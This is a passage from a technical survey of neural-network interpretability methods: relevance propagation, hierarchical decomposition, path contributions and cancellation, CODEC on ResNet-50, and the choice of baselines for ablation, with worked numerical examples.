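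Because the relevance started at a class, the graph shows which earlier units supported that class through the channel. These can differ from the units that made the channel active. Achtibat and colleagues compared four channels that responded to buttons or keys and had similar activation maps. On a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Starting the pass at one of the channel's own units shows what the channel depends on regardless of class.

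They also choose a channel's example images by relevance instead of activation. Several channels of a VGG-16 seemed to respond to white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most. The images with the highest relevance showed that the network used these channels to detect written characters, including a watermark on a photograph of a safe. Setting the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, changed the confidence in "safe", but the network did not need them to classify the photograph correctly. One of these channels was also relevant to watermarked pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, and to spider webs and a puma's whiskers, so deleting it would remove legitimate evidence along with the watermark.

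In a user study, 25 people per method judged whether a black border had influenced a network's prediction. Those who saw Concept Relevance Propagation recognised the influence in 89.1% of cases where it existed and correctly rejected it in 72.6% of cases where it did not. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients, close to guessing. Participants rated Concept Relevance Propagation lowest for clarity. It was also shown with example images that the other methods lacked, so the study tests the method and the images together. The study does not check whether the links between channels are correct.

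*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) extends the method from networks that classify photographs to networks that outline or locate objects. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network that takes DNA sequences as input. Masking all but one channel in a layer shows which bases contribute, through that channel, to a prediction about a particular cell type.

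### Hierarchical decomposition

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, start a new backward pass at every unit they want to explain. Their procedure, gradient-based activation propagation, combines gradient times activation with the selection step of a greedy trace:

1. Compute gradient times activation for every unit in an earlier layer.
2. Average these scores over all positions in each channel, and keep the channels with the highest averages, for example the top three.
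3. In each of these channels, find the unit with the highest score.
4. Treat that unit as a new target and repeat.

The steps run between the last convolutional layers of VGG-16's five stages, so each step spans pooling and up to three convolutions. Within a step, the gradient includes every active path. The procedure loses information only when it selects channels, which it does five times on the way to the first stage instead of at all 13 convolutional layers.

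Selecting three channels per step keeps the result readable, with 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 units in the full tree. Following one unit per channel through all 13 layers would produce about 2·10³¹ chains (the paper gives 2.5·10²², but the product it prints is larger). In one example, "person" leads to channels for a face and a hand, and the face channel leads to channels for an eye, a nose and a lower jaw.

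To check the scores, Cheng and colleagues replaced one channel at a time with its average activation and measured how much the target's value fell. The table gives the correlations with that fall on ImageNet:

| Target and earlier layer | Gradient times activation, averaged | Gradient alone, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Class to stage 5 | 0.985 | 0.623 |
| Stage 5 to stage 4 | 0.959 | 0.421 |
| Stage 4 to stage 3 | 0.933 | 0.497 |
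| Stage 3 to stage 2 | 0.898 | 0.545 |
| Stage 2 to stage 1 | 0.895 | 0.472 |

Most of these targets are hidden units, so this is more direct evidence for tracing features than a test on class scores. One pass took about 50 milliseconds, while removing every channel in turn took 10 seconds. Results on a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, were almost the same. But the test removes channels one at a time, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that several channels often represent something together. In late layers, many of the selected channels had strongly overlapping maps, which the researchers merged for display.

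They also rebuilt the network's predictions using only the top 16 channels in each decomposition. The reduced network was about as accurate as the original and agreed with it on almost all images. It can still use many channels, though, because 16 choices at each step can reach 256 of the 512 channels in stage 4 and every channel in the stages below.

Their best diagnostic case is a dog that VGG-16 classified as a cat with 99% probability. The decomposition attributed 32.3% of the decision to a channel in stage 5, and traced that channel back to a stage-4 channel that responds to cats' ears. This suggested that the dog's ear had contributed to the error, and when they covered it, the network predicted "dog" with 65% probability.

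In another case, an adversarial attack changed the network's prediction from "picket fence" to "church". The peak values of the four most important fence channels fell by 4.7 to 14.5, and those of the four most important church channels rose by 5.5 to 16.4. Unlike the pixels traced by Mopuri and colleagues, this comparison of channels shows which evidence the attack changed.

### When the later weights stop mattering

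A serious objection to several backward rules is that their results barely depend on the layers near the target. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, to see whether the explanation changed. With some methods, the explanation hardly changed. Sixt and colleagues found the same problem in many more methods, including positive-only LRP and Excitation Backprop, and explained its cause.

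The positive-only rule represents each layer as a matrix with no negative entries. Each column shows how one later unit's credit is divided among the earlier units, so its entries add up to 1. Passing credit through two layers means multiplying their matrices, which makes each column of the product a weighted average of the lower matrix's columns. These averages differ less from one another than the original columns do, so repeated averaging makes all the columns alike.

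Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 60% of its credit to the first unit below and 40% to the second, and the second does the reverse:

| Layers passed | Shares if the target is the first unit | Shares if the target is the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

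After three layers, the two targets appear to depend on the same units in the same proportions. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of nonnegative matrices generally converges to a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit with no all-zero columns and no two columns at right angles. In their simulations of a network like VGG-16, matrices with only positive entries became indistinguishable from rank 1 after seven multiplications.

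Negative entries can prevent this. If each unit instead passes 150% of its credit to one unit and −50% to the other, the shares from the first target go from 1 and 0 to 1.5 and −0.5, and then to 2.5 and −1.5. The targets become easier to tell apart, but the shares keep growing, which may explain why rules with negative relevance tend to give noisier maps.

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues started the pass from pairs of random vectors and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They used 200 images, with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network:

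| Rule | Does it lose track of the starting vector? |
|---|---|
| Basic LRP, which matches gradient times activation | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| Positive-only LRP, the same rule as Excitation Backprop | Yes, even in the six-layer network |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably in ResNet-50, less in VGG-16 |
| Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative gradients at each ReLU | Yes, for a different reason |

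DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its rule lets positive and negative scores affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Integrated gradients and conductance avoid it because they use true gradients. The contrastive form of Excitation Backprop adds negative entries only at the top, so Sixt and colleagues call it a partial repair that leaves the lower layers unchanged.

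Convolutions slow the convergence. A 1×1 convolution mixes channels but not positions, so the shares become alike only within each position. Larger filters mix positions gradually. For this reason, combining basic LRP in the fully connected layers with the α–β rule in the convolutions gave maps for VGG-16 that did change with the later weights. But the change only strengthened or weakened broad regions of the map, without altering the detail inside them. The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, whose last feature maps measure only 7×7.

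The number of layers therefore matters a great deal when tracing features. Over one or two layers, the positive-only rule still reflects the target's own weights, but over ten it may return nearly the same early units for any target at that position. Concept Relevance Propagation can run on any LRP rule and inherits that rule's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues select units by true gradients, and their maps changed when they randomised a ResNet-18. However, they draw the pattern behind each selected unit with Guided Backpropagation, so the choice of units is more trustworthy than the pictures of them.

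### The alignment reply

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that these maps are insensitive to random weights but dispute the reason. They argue that the maps show which input information the network used, and that reading them as importance scores is a mistake.

Their argument begins with a single hidden layer with random weights. A unit is active only if the angle between its weight vector and the input is less than 90 degrees. The ordinary gradient adds some of the active units' weight vectors and subtracts others. Positive-only LRP, Guided Backpropagation and similar rules filter out negative terms, so they mostly add. With many units whose weights are spread evenly over all directions, the sum points in nearly the same direction as the input. A second theorem shows that when the scores in a layer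 resemble its activations, the result in the layer below resembles the input more closely. Randomising the later weights does not disrupt this process, so the map barely changes.

The alignment theory also covers Guided Backpropagation, which doesn't multiply nonnegative matrices. To test it against Sixt and colleagues' explanation, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in VGG-16's later layers instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers. The maps lost much of their content, as the alignment theory predicts, whereas Zheng and colleagues read Sixt and colleagues' theory as predicting no change. The test is not decisive, because deleting most of the weights can also create the empty or perpendicular columns that the rank-1 theorem excludes.

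The theorems fit random networks better than trained ones. In a trained VGG-16, the weight vectors were less perpendicular and less equal in length than the second theorem requires, and the maps resembled the input less. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't make these rules suitable for finding dependencies. A map of the information that many active units retain may be useful for studying a whole layer, but it can't show why one target unit responded and its neighbour did not.

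### Attributions that cannot be right

Randomising weights tests whether a method responds to the network, while Rao tested whether it assigns credit to places that could not have influenced the score. Rao arranged four photographs in a 2×2 grid but processed each one separately, with its own classifier at the end. The score for the top-left photograph therefore has no connection to the other three, and any credit they receive is an error. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class.

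A method's score is the share of its positive credit that falls in the correct cell, so an even spread would give 0.25. On VGG-11 and ResNet-18, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM gave credit to both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages gradients over all positions before using them. Any method that passes credit only along real connections should do well on this test. Doing well is a minimum requirement, and as Rao acknowledges, the test does not measure whether credit is correct within a cell.

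An ordinary grid, in which the network processes all four photographs together, is a harder test, but the right answer is uncertain because different cells may share features that the network uses, as when they show two breeds of dog. On this test, the gradient-based methods did poorly at the pixel level, where positive credit was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM.

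Blurring the pixel scores improved the results considerably. With a wide enough blur, integrated gradients on VGG-11 outperformed Grad-CAM at the last layer, which suggests that much of the noise consists of nearby positive and negative scores that cancel out. For gradient times input, blurring helped on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation. Rao attributes this to batch normalisation centring values around zero, so that the sign of a contribution becomes nearly arbitrary and the biases carry the information about direction. The bias problem from the small examples therefore visibly affects full networks.

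*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) added LRP to these tests. One configuration outperformed every other method at all layers, and LRP scored high on the ordinary grid when its rule strongly favoured positive contributions. The grid measures something different from the test used by Sixt and colleagues, whose findings these results seem to contradict. Picking one cell out of four requires only that broad regions of the map respond to the target, and the combined rule for VGG-16 could already achieve this. The grid does not test whether a method can separate channels at the same position, which is necessary for tracing hidden units.

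The same paper notes that LRP can give very different maps for two networks that compute the same function. For example, when batch normalisation has a negative factor γ, a positive-only pass that treats it and the convolution before it as separate layers can credit inputs that lowered the target. Absorbing the normalisation into the convolution first, as when reading weights, removes this error.

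## Scoring whole paths and finding cancellation

A backward pass gives each earlier unit a single score, the sum of its effects on the target along every path between them. If the unit excites the target along one path and inhibits it along another, the two effects can cancel, so a unit with two strong effects may get the same score as a unit with none. Expanded weights have the same weakness, which is why the texture channels that feed the boundary detector |L − R| seemed to have no influence on it. Scoring each path separately keeps the opposing effects apart.

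Cancellation also makes the scores of units sensitive to small estimation errors. Suppose an earlier unit adds 10 to the target directly and subtracts 9 through other layers, so its true effect is 1. If a gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this in Pythia-12B, a language model. It compares a gradient-based estimate of each unit's effect on the model's prediction with the effect measured by replacing the unit's value. The paper examines three units whose effects were badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect routes must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third unit had no direct route to the output, so its low estimate needs another explanation.

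### Splitting integrated gradients into paths

Liu, Faragalla, Ganguli and Baccus derive a score for whole paths in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026). They start from integrated gradients, whose pixel scores add up to the change in the target between the baseline x′ and the image x:

y(x) − y(x′) = Σ ∫ ∂y/∂x(i) · dx(i)/dα dα, for α from 0 to 1, summed over the pixels i

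By the chain rule, the gradient ∂y/∂x(i) is itself a sum over all paths from the pixel to the target. Each path supplies the product of the derivatives along its connections. If a(l) is the value of the path's unit in layer l, with the pixel in layer 0 and the target in layer L, then moving the sum over paths outside the integral leaves one term for each path:

C(path) = ∫ ∂a(L)/∂a(L−1) ··· ∂a(2)/∂a(1) · ∂a(1)/∂a(0) · da(0)/dα dα

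This term is the path's contribution. In a network of convolutions and ReLUs, each derivative is the connecting weight if the later unit's ReLU is on, and zero if off. The contribution is therefore the change in the pixel, times the product of the weights along the path, times the fraction of the line on which every ReLU on the path is on. That fraction was six sevenths in the four-input example. Expanded weights use the same products but treat every ReLU as always on.

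Every path appears in the sum exactly once, so the contributions add up to the change in the target. They also add up within any group of paths:

| Paths included in the sum | Result |
|---|---|
| All paths that start at one pixel | The pixel's integrated gradient |
| All paths through one hidden unit | The unit's conductance |
| All paths through one channel | The channel's contribution |
| All paths that stay inside a circuit | The circuit's contribution |
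| All paths | The change in the target from its baseline value |

Liu and colleagues call this property hierarchical completeness. It puts excitation and inhibition on the same scale at every level, so a researcher can see how much of each cancels out when paths are combined into units.

The formula for scoring a single path predates the work of Liu and colleagues. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) derived it from the chain rule in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, and required the path scores to add up to the influence of the input. Grouping the terms of that sum by unit or channel is a small further step. Liu and colleagues mainly add measurements of cancellation at different levels and a search for the strongest paths.

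Lu and colleagues used the scores to study how a recurrent language model, which reads one word at a time, chooses between verb forms such as "run" and "runs". In one set of sentences, which had a second noun and an adverb between the subject and the verb, 41,561 paths led from the subject to the choice of verb. A single path carried 7% of the positive total when the subject was singular and 3% when it was plural. When the second noun had the opposite number from the subject, it acted through the equivalent path and pushed the model toward the wrong verb form. Disabling that noun's path by fixing its values at their averages raised accuracy from 96% to 99%. Disabling the subject's path instead lowered accuracy to 55%, close to guessing.

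### A toy network

Liu and colleagues illustrate cancellation with a network that has two inputs, a and b, one hidden unit c = a·b, and the output d = a + b − c. Each input reaches the output directly and through c. (The hidden unit multiplies its inputs, unlike a unit in an ordinary convolution, which makes the integrals easy to calculate.)

Take a = 1 and b = 2, with a baseline of zero for both, so that the inputs at point α on the line are α and 2α. The direct path from a has a derivative of 1 throughout and contributes 1. On the path from a through c, the derivative of c with respect to a is b = 2α, and the derivative of d with respect to c is −1. The contribution is

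∫ (−1) · 2α · 1 dα = −1

The net score of a is therefore 0. The direct path from b contributes 2 and its path through c contributes −1, so the net score of b is 1, which is the whole output. Two paths pass through c, one from each input, and each contributes −1, so the score of c is −2.

The input scores attribute the whole output to b and none to a, even though setting a to zero raises the output from 1 to 2 and setting b to zero leaves it at 1. Adding a raises the output by 1 when b is absent and lowers it by 1 when b is present. These two effects average to zero in a's net score, but the path scores show both.

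Researchers can also test a path by intervention, with a method called path patching, which gives the path its baseline input while the other paths keep theirs. The result depends on which other paths are already at baseline:

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of restoring only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a to c to d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b to c to d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
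| b to d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Removing either path through c removes the whole product, so the third column includes it twice. Restoring either path alone produces no product, so the fourth column leaves it out. Only the contributions add up to the actual output. In this example they equal the Shapley values, which average a path's effect over every combination of the other paths, but in most networks they differ from the Shapley values.

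### Searching for the strongest paths

The number of paths multiplies with every layer, so listing them all is possible only in small networks. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a greedy search on a transformer with at least 10¹¹ paths. The search starts with all the paths between a word and the output, then fixes one unit per layer, each time choosing the unit whose paths have the largest total influence. It considers complete routes to the output, unlike a trace that looks only one layer back. But it ranks units by net influence, so it can discard a unit whose strong paths cancel, and it is not guaranteed to find the best result.

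Liu and colleagues instead use a best-first search, which finds the k paths with the largest absolute contributions:

1. For every unit, calculate the largest absolute product that any route from it to the target could have.
2. Start with the incomplete paths that contain only an input unit.
3. Give each incomplete path an upper bound, which is the size of its product so far times the largest product still possible.
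4. Extend the incomplete path with the highest bound by one layer, in every possible way. Give complete paths their exact scores.
5. When a complete path has the highest number on the list, return it. Repeat until k paths have come out.

A returned path must be at least as strong as every path not yet returned, because no unfinished path can exceed its bound. In the earlier example, a greedy trace chose unit P over unit Q. If we search down from the target by the same logic, the best possible path through P is worth 0.5 and the best through Q is worth 4, so the search follows Q first and returns the strongest path without exploring P.

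The integral makes the bound looser. The search calculates the largest remaining product separately at each step along the line from baseline to image, and a different route may be best at each step. The sum of these maxima can therefore be much higher than the score of any single path, and the search then extends paths that turn out to be weak. There is no guaranteed limit on how long this takes.

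The search found the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5·10²⁸ paths in a network with 12 layers of 128 units. It took 11 minutes on a laptop, but memory use peaked at 80 GB, more than twice what the machine had. Storing the derivatives between just one pair of layers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, would take 2.5 TB. Memory use matters for large convolutional networks, and so does the difficulty of bounding paths between whole channels. These paths are harder to bound than paths between single units because each channel contains many units with different connections.

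The exact search also made it possible to test simpler searches. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers, a search that kept the strongest connections in each layer had to list about 100 times the number of paths requested to find all the true top paths. A search that kept the strongest units had to list about 10,000 times the number requested.

Fewer than 0.1% of the paths in that classifier accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the connections in a layer and nearly 10% of the units. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. That is true as a fraction, but the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is about 13 units. A short list of paths may describe one effect well, but a complete account of the output would be far longer in paths than in units.

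### A silent unit in a digit classifier

The clearest demonstration of cancellation comes from this kind of classifier, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues looked for a unit in the first hidden layer that was often active and generally important, but whose activation poorly predicted its contribution. The unit they chose inhibits the output for "3" on images of other digits, but contributes almost nothing to that output on images of a 3, even though it is active there too.

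The unit had little net effect on the output for "3" because strong paths cancelled, not because all its paths were weak. It has 128·128 = 16,384 paths through the next two layers to that output. Averaged over images of 3s, their positive and negative contributions were almost equal in size. Each total was similar in size to those in cases where the same unit had a large net effect, such as its excitation of the output for "9". Some units in the second hidden layer also had near-zero net effects despite strong opposing paths, while others had only weak paths. A method that scores units can't distinguish these two cases.

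The researchers selected this unit because its net effect was small, so they also measured cancellation throughout the first hidden layer, for every combination of digit and output. They divided the gross contribution, which counts both excitation and inhibition as positive, by the size of the net contribution. The ratio was roughly three times as large when they split a unit's effect into paths as when they split it only into its outgoing connections. Networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly the same distribution.

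Splitting a total more finely can never reduce the gross amount, so an increase was certain and only the size of the increase is informative. A high ratio of gross to net also doesn't show that training caused the cancellation, because 16,384 paths of equal size with random, independent signs would typically have a net effect of about 1/128 of the gross. An untrained network would be a useful control here, as it would be for greedy traces.

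Path patching gave similar results for this unit. Liu and colleagues took its 100 strongest paths and measured the effect of patching each one in 3,001 combinations with other units set to baseline. The contributions followed these effects closely. Patching all the excitatory paths or all the inhibitory paths at once also changed the output by about as much as the contributions predicted. The opposing effects are therefore not just a by-product of how the formula divides the output.

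### Excitation and inhibition in a model retina

Models of the retina are a natural place to look for opposing paths, because they are small convolutional networks and inhibition is central to how the real retina works. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) trained three-layer networks to predict how ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, respond to natural images. Each hidden layer had eight channels, which play the role of cell types. Some hidden units responded much like real interneurons, the cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells, which had been recorded separately and never used in training, so a path through such a model can suggest a route through real cells.

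Earlier work on these models scored one layer at a time. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, divided a salamander ganglion cell's predicted response among the 10,368 units of the first hidden layer. They studied the burst of activity that follows when one flash is missing from a regular series. They could add up the scores in each channel because the flashes filled the whole visual field. Three of the eight channels, two that respond to light and one that responds to darkness, were enough to reproduce the burst and its timing. The scores show which channels matter in one layer, but not the routes their signals take through the next.

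Liu and colleagues scored those routes in a model of the mouse retina with 16 channels in each hidden layer. Pairing one channel from each layer gives every ganglion cell 16·16 = 256 channel paths. Each channel path sums many paths between single units at different positions, so any cancellation between positions has already happened in the sum.

Liu and colleagues tracked the contributions of these paths for one cell during a natural movie. Nearly every channel carried both excitation and inhibition. The strongest excitatory and inhibitory paths peaked at the same moments and ended in the same second-layer channels, which shows where the two cancelled. They suggest that the inhibition sharpens each burst of firing instead of constantly suppressing the cell.

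They then asked how many paths are needed to explain what the cell responds to at a given moment. They used the gradient of the cell's firing rate with respect to the movie to describe this. The gradient, called the instantaneous receptive field, resembles an effective receptive field for a single input. At one peak in firing, the sum of three of the 256 paths had a correlation of 0.95 with this field.

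To find paths that act together, they applied principal component analysis to the 256 contributions over time. This method finds patterns that account for as much of the variation as possible. Four patterns, which they call circuits, explained 88% of the variance. Even counting only paths above 5% of each circuit's maximum, the circuits contain 15, 45, 59 and 70 paths.

The example cell was fairly typical in this respect, since the first four circuits explained a median of 82% across all 36 recorded cells. The gross contribution was a median of 6.2 times the net (range 2.7 to 12.8), and inhibition made up 45% of the gross. The main circuits of cells that respond to light were more similar to one another than to those of cells that respond to darkness.

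These results describe the model, which is an imperfect copy of the retina. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.42 with the cells' average responses to a repeated movie, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. The paths do not seem to be an accident of one training run, because a second model, trained from a different random seed, gave almost the same circuits and the same amount of cancellation for the example cell.

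### Contribution decomposition in ResNet-50

Scoring every path is not yet practical in a large image classifier. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead look for groups of channels that contribute together, using a method they call CODEC.

They applied it to ResNet-50 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each image, the target was the class with the highest score. They calculated the conductance of every unit in a layer, using ten steps from the baseline, and summed the results over all positions in each channel. This gave each layer a table with one row per channel and one column per image. Computing the tables for 16 layers took about four hours on one GPU.

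To measure how unevenly the contributions are distributed, they used the Hoyer index. For n channels with contributions c, it is

(√n − Σ|c|/√(Σc²))/(√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer examined, and became sparser with depth. Part of the difference in sparsity between contributions and activations is expected, because a contribution measures only a channel's effect on one class, while an activation may be useful for any of the 1,000.

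Melander and colleagues also summed the positive and negative contributions within each channel separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals tended to have large negative totals as well. This relationship weakened with depth, and later channels tended to make contributions of mainly one sign. The net score of an early channel therefore hides more cancellation than that of a late one, even before its paths are considered separately.

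CODEC next describes each column of the table as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called modes. Suppose four channels contribute 2, 1, 0 and 0 on one image, 0, 0, 3 and 1 on a second, and 2, 1, 3 and 1 on a third. Two modes, one for each pair of channels, reproduce the contributions on all three images, and the third image uses both. CODEC learns the modes with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct its input from a few active components. The network learns a nonnegative matrix D, whose columns are the modes, and a list of loadings z for each image, so that D·z is close to the image's contributions. It sets loadings below a threshold to zero. There were three times as many available modes as channels, and the reconstructions explained an average of 85% of the variance.

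Modes built from contributions matched ImageNet classes more closely than modes built from activations, particularly in the middle layers. The autoencoder received no labels, but contributions still had an advantage in this comparison because each one is measured towards the class the network predicted. The gradient therefore adds information about that class, which the activations in a middle layer don't contain.

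The interventions are stronger evidence. Melander and colleagues zeroed the channels with the largest weights in the modes most closely related to a class. For the black widow spider, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across classes, choosing channels by contribution modes worked better than choosing them by activation modes, and required fewer channels. The effect became much stronger between the sixth and seventh blocks. The same approach removed the network's ability to recognise dogs of any breed.

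CODEC was less effective on ViT-B, a vision transformer, although contributions were still a better guide than activations. Its modes use only positive contributions, so they leave out inhibition. Because CODEC analyses each layer separately, it can show that a group of channels in one layer supports "black widow", but not which channels in the layer below feed that group. Using a hidden unit as the target and scoring paths would identify those channels.

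### Baselines and network size

A path's contribution measures its part in the change from the baseline to the image, so it can depend on the choice of baseline. In the toy network, if the baseline is a = 0 and b = 2, only a changes. The direct path from a still contributes 1, but the path through c now contributes −2. The net score of a is therefore −1, which matches the effect of removing a while b is present.

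For the silent unit, Liu and colleagues compared the black baseline with a grey image, a white image and the average of all digits. Excitation and inhibition remained large and similar in size, and the lists of the strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80%. On a few images, however, almost every path changed sign. This happens when the unit's value on the image lies between its values on the two baselines. For example, if the value is 1 on black, 2 on the image and 3 on grey, it rises from the black baseline but falls from the grey one. In the retinal model, the median ratio of gross to net contribution was 6.2 with the average frame of the movie as the baseline, 6.4 with black and 8.2 with grey. The finding that cancellation occurs is therefore more reliable than the measured amount.

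The number of steps along the line also matters. In the retinal model, the ten strongest paths were the same with 4 steps as with 128. Liu and colleagues used 512 steps for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which brought the summed contributions to within about 1% of the true change for the four classes they tested.

That transformer is the largest network in their experiments, and they did not score its full paths. Instead, they took two of its blocks at a time and grouped the paths by which of the 12 attention heads, if any, each path passed through in each block. Paths through a head in both blocks often had similar amounts of excitation and inhibition, which left a small net effect, so cancellation is not limited to small networks. But most of the detailed results about paths come from digit classifiers with 128 units per layer and from retinal models with two hidden layers of channels.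 VGG-16 has far too many full paths to score one by one, but the number is manageable over two or three adjacent layers. There, a feature in a large convolutional network can be the target, as a ganglion cell is in the retinal model.

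## Removing earlier units and pruning to a circuit

The scores in the last three sections divide up a value that the network has already computed. Ablation measures dependence by changing the computation instead. A researcher replaces an earlier unit's value with a baseline, runs the layers above it again and records how much the target changes. If a is the unit's actual value on the image, b is the baseline and y(v) is the target's value when the unit has the value v, then

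effect = y(a) − y(b)

A positive effect means that the unit supported the target, and a negative one that it held the target down.

The baseline can replace one unit, a whole channel or a single connection. Removing a channel cuts every path through it, while removing a connection changes only what one later channel receives, so the earlier channel can still affect the target through other connections.

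### Effects that do not add up

In the four-input example, setting inputs to zero has these effects:

| Removed | Sum before the ReLU | Target | Fall in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | – |
| First | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| First and second | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Removing the first input alone lowers the target by 2 and removing the second alone lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by only 3. Removing the second input brings the target to zero, so also removing the first has no further effect. The effect of removing a unit therefore depends on which other units are still in place.

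Redundancy can hide units that the target depends on. Suppose a max-pooling window holds 6, 6, 1 and 1. Removing either 6 leaves the output at 6, while removing both lowers it to 1. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that the target depends on neither. Testing pairs would reveal this case, but a layer of 64 channels has 2,016 pairs and about 1.8·10¹⁹ subsets, so testing every subset is infeasible.

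Later layers can also offset a removal. If the removed unit excites both the target and an inhibitor of the target, the target loses some inhibition along with the excitation, as with the cancelling paths of the previous section. Researchers who study language models call this compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are already active in the intact model, rather than switched on by damage. In four language models, they gradually changed the signal of the most important units and found that 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 opposed the signal even in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition. Convolutional networks can contain the same arrangement of excitation and inhibition, but these experiments don't show how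 common it is there.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is the simplest baseline, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. A channel that ends in a ReLU at least takes the value zero on some images, but the problem is worse for channels that are almost always active. In the four-input example, setting the second input to zero lowers the target by 3, while setting it to the average of 2.8 assumed earlier lowers the target by only 0.2. The larger drop includes the loss of the input's average contribution, which the later weights and biases adapted to during training. Zeroing many such channels at once can move the sums in later layers far outside their usual range.

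Replacing a unit's activation with its average preserves its average input to later units, but the average can be a value the unit never produces. For example, a unit that is 0 on half the images and 10 on the rest has an average of 5. Averaging a curve detector's activation map at each position over many photographs gives a faint, nearly even map, unlike the map from any single photograph.

The effect of replacing activations with their average also depends on which images the average comes from. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares average replacement in an image classifier with control changes of matched size. On images 384 pixels wide, the difference between the two was 0.23 percentage points when the averages came from images of that size, and −0.005 points, indistinguishable from zero, when they came from 224-pixel images. The mismatched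 averages pushed both the ablation and the control outside the normal range, which hid the difference between them.

Resampling replaces the unit's value with its value on another image and repeats this for many images, so every replacement is a value the unit really takes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that resampling averages the effects of many values, whereas average replacement measures the effect of one average value. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the third input in our example is 0 on nine images in ten and 10 on the tenth. Its average is 1, which is also its value here, so average replacement changes nothing. Resampling gives a target of 4.5 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 4.05, which is 1.05 above the original.

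Resampled values can still form combinations that never occur together. If one channel gets its value from a photograph of a church while the others respond to a dog, the later layers lose some evidence for the dog and gain false evidence for a church. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with whichever constant damages the model's output least, averaged over many inputs. (If the output responds linearly and the damage is the squared error, this constant is the average.)

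The method was tested on GPT-2, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, inserting the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as inserting zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as inserting the average. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the inserted value rather than the missing information. The proportions may differ in a convolutional network.

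*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that average and resampled replacements delete only the information that varies across the reference images. If every reference image shows a dog, the information common to all the dogs remains. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use this property to isolate the effect of an object. They cut the object out of each photograph, fill the gap with plausible background and take the replacement values from the edited version. Since the background is nearly the same in both versions, the replacement mostly removes information about the object. They work with vision transformers, but the same method could work for convolutional networks.

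### Keeping a circuit and removing it

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is thought to compute a feature. One way to test a circuit is to keep it and replace everything else in the network. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if its performance on a task is at most a small tolerance below the full network's. The reverse test is to remove only the circuit and measure how much performance drops.

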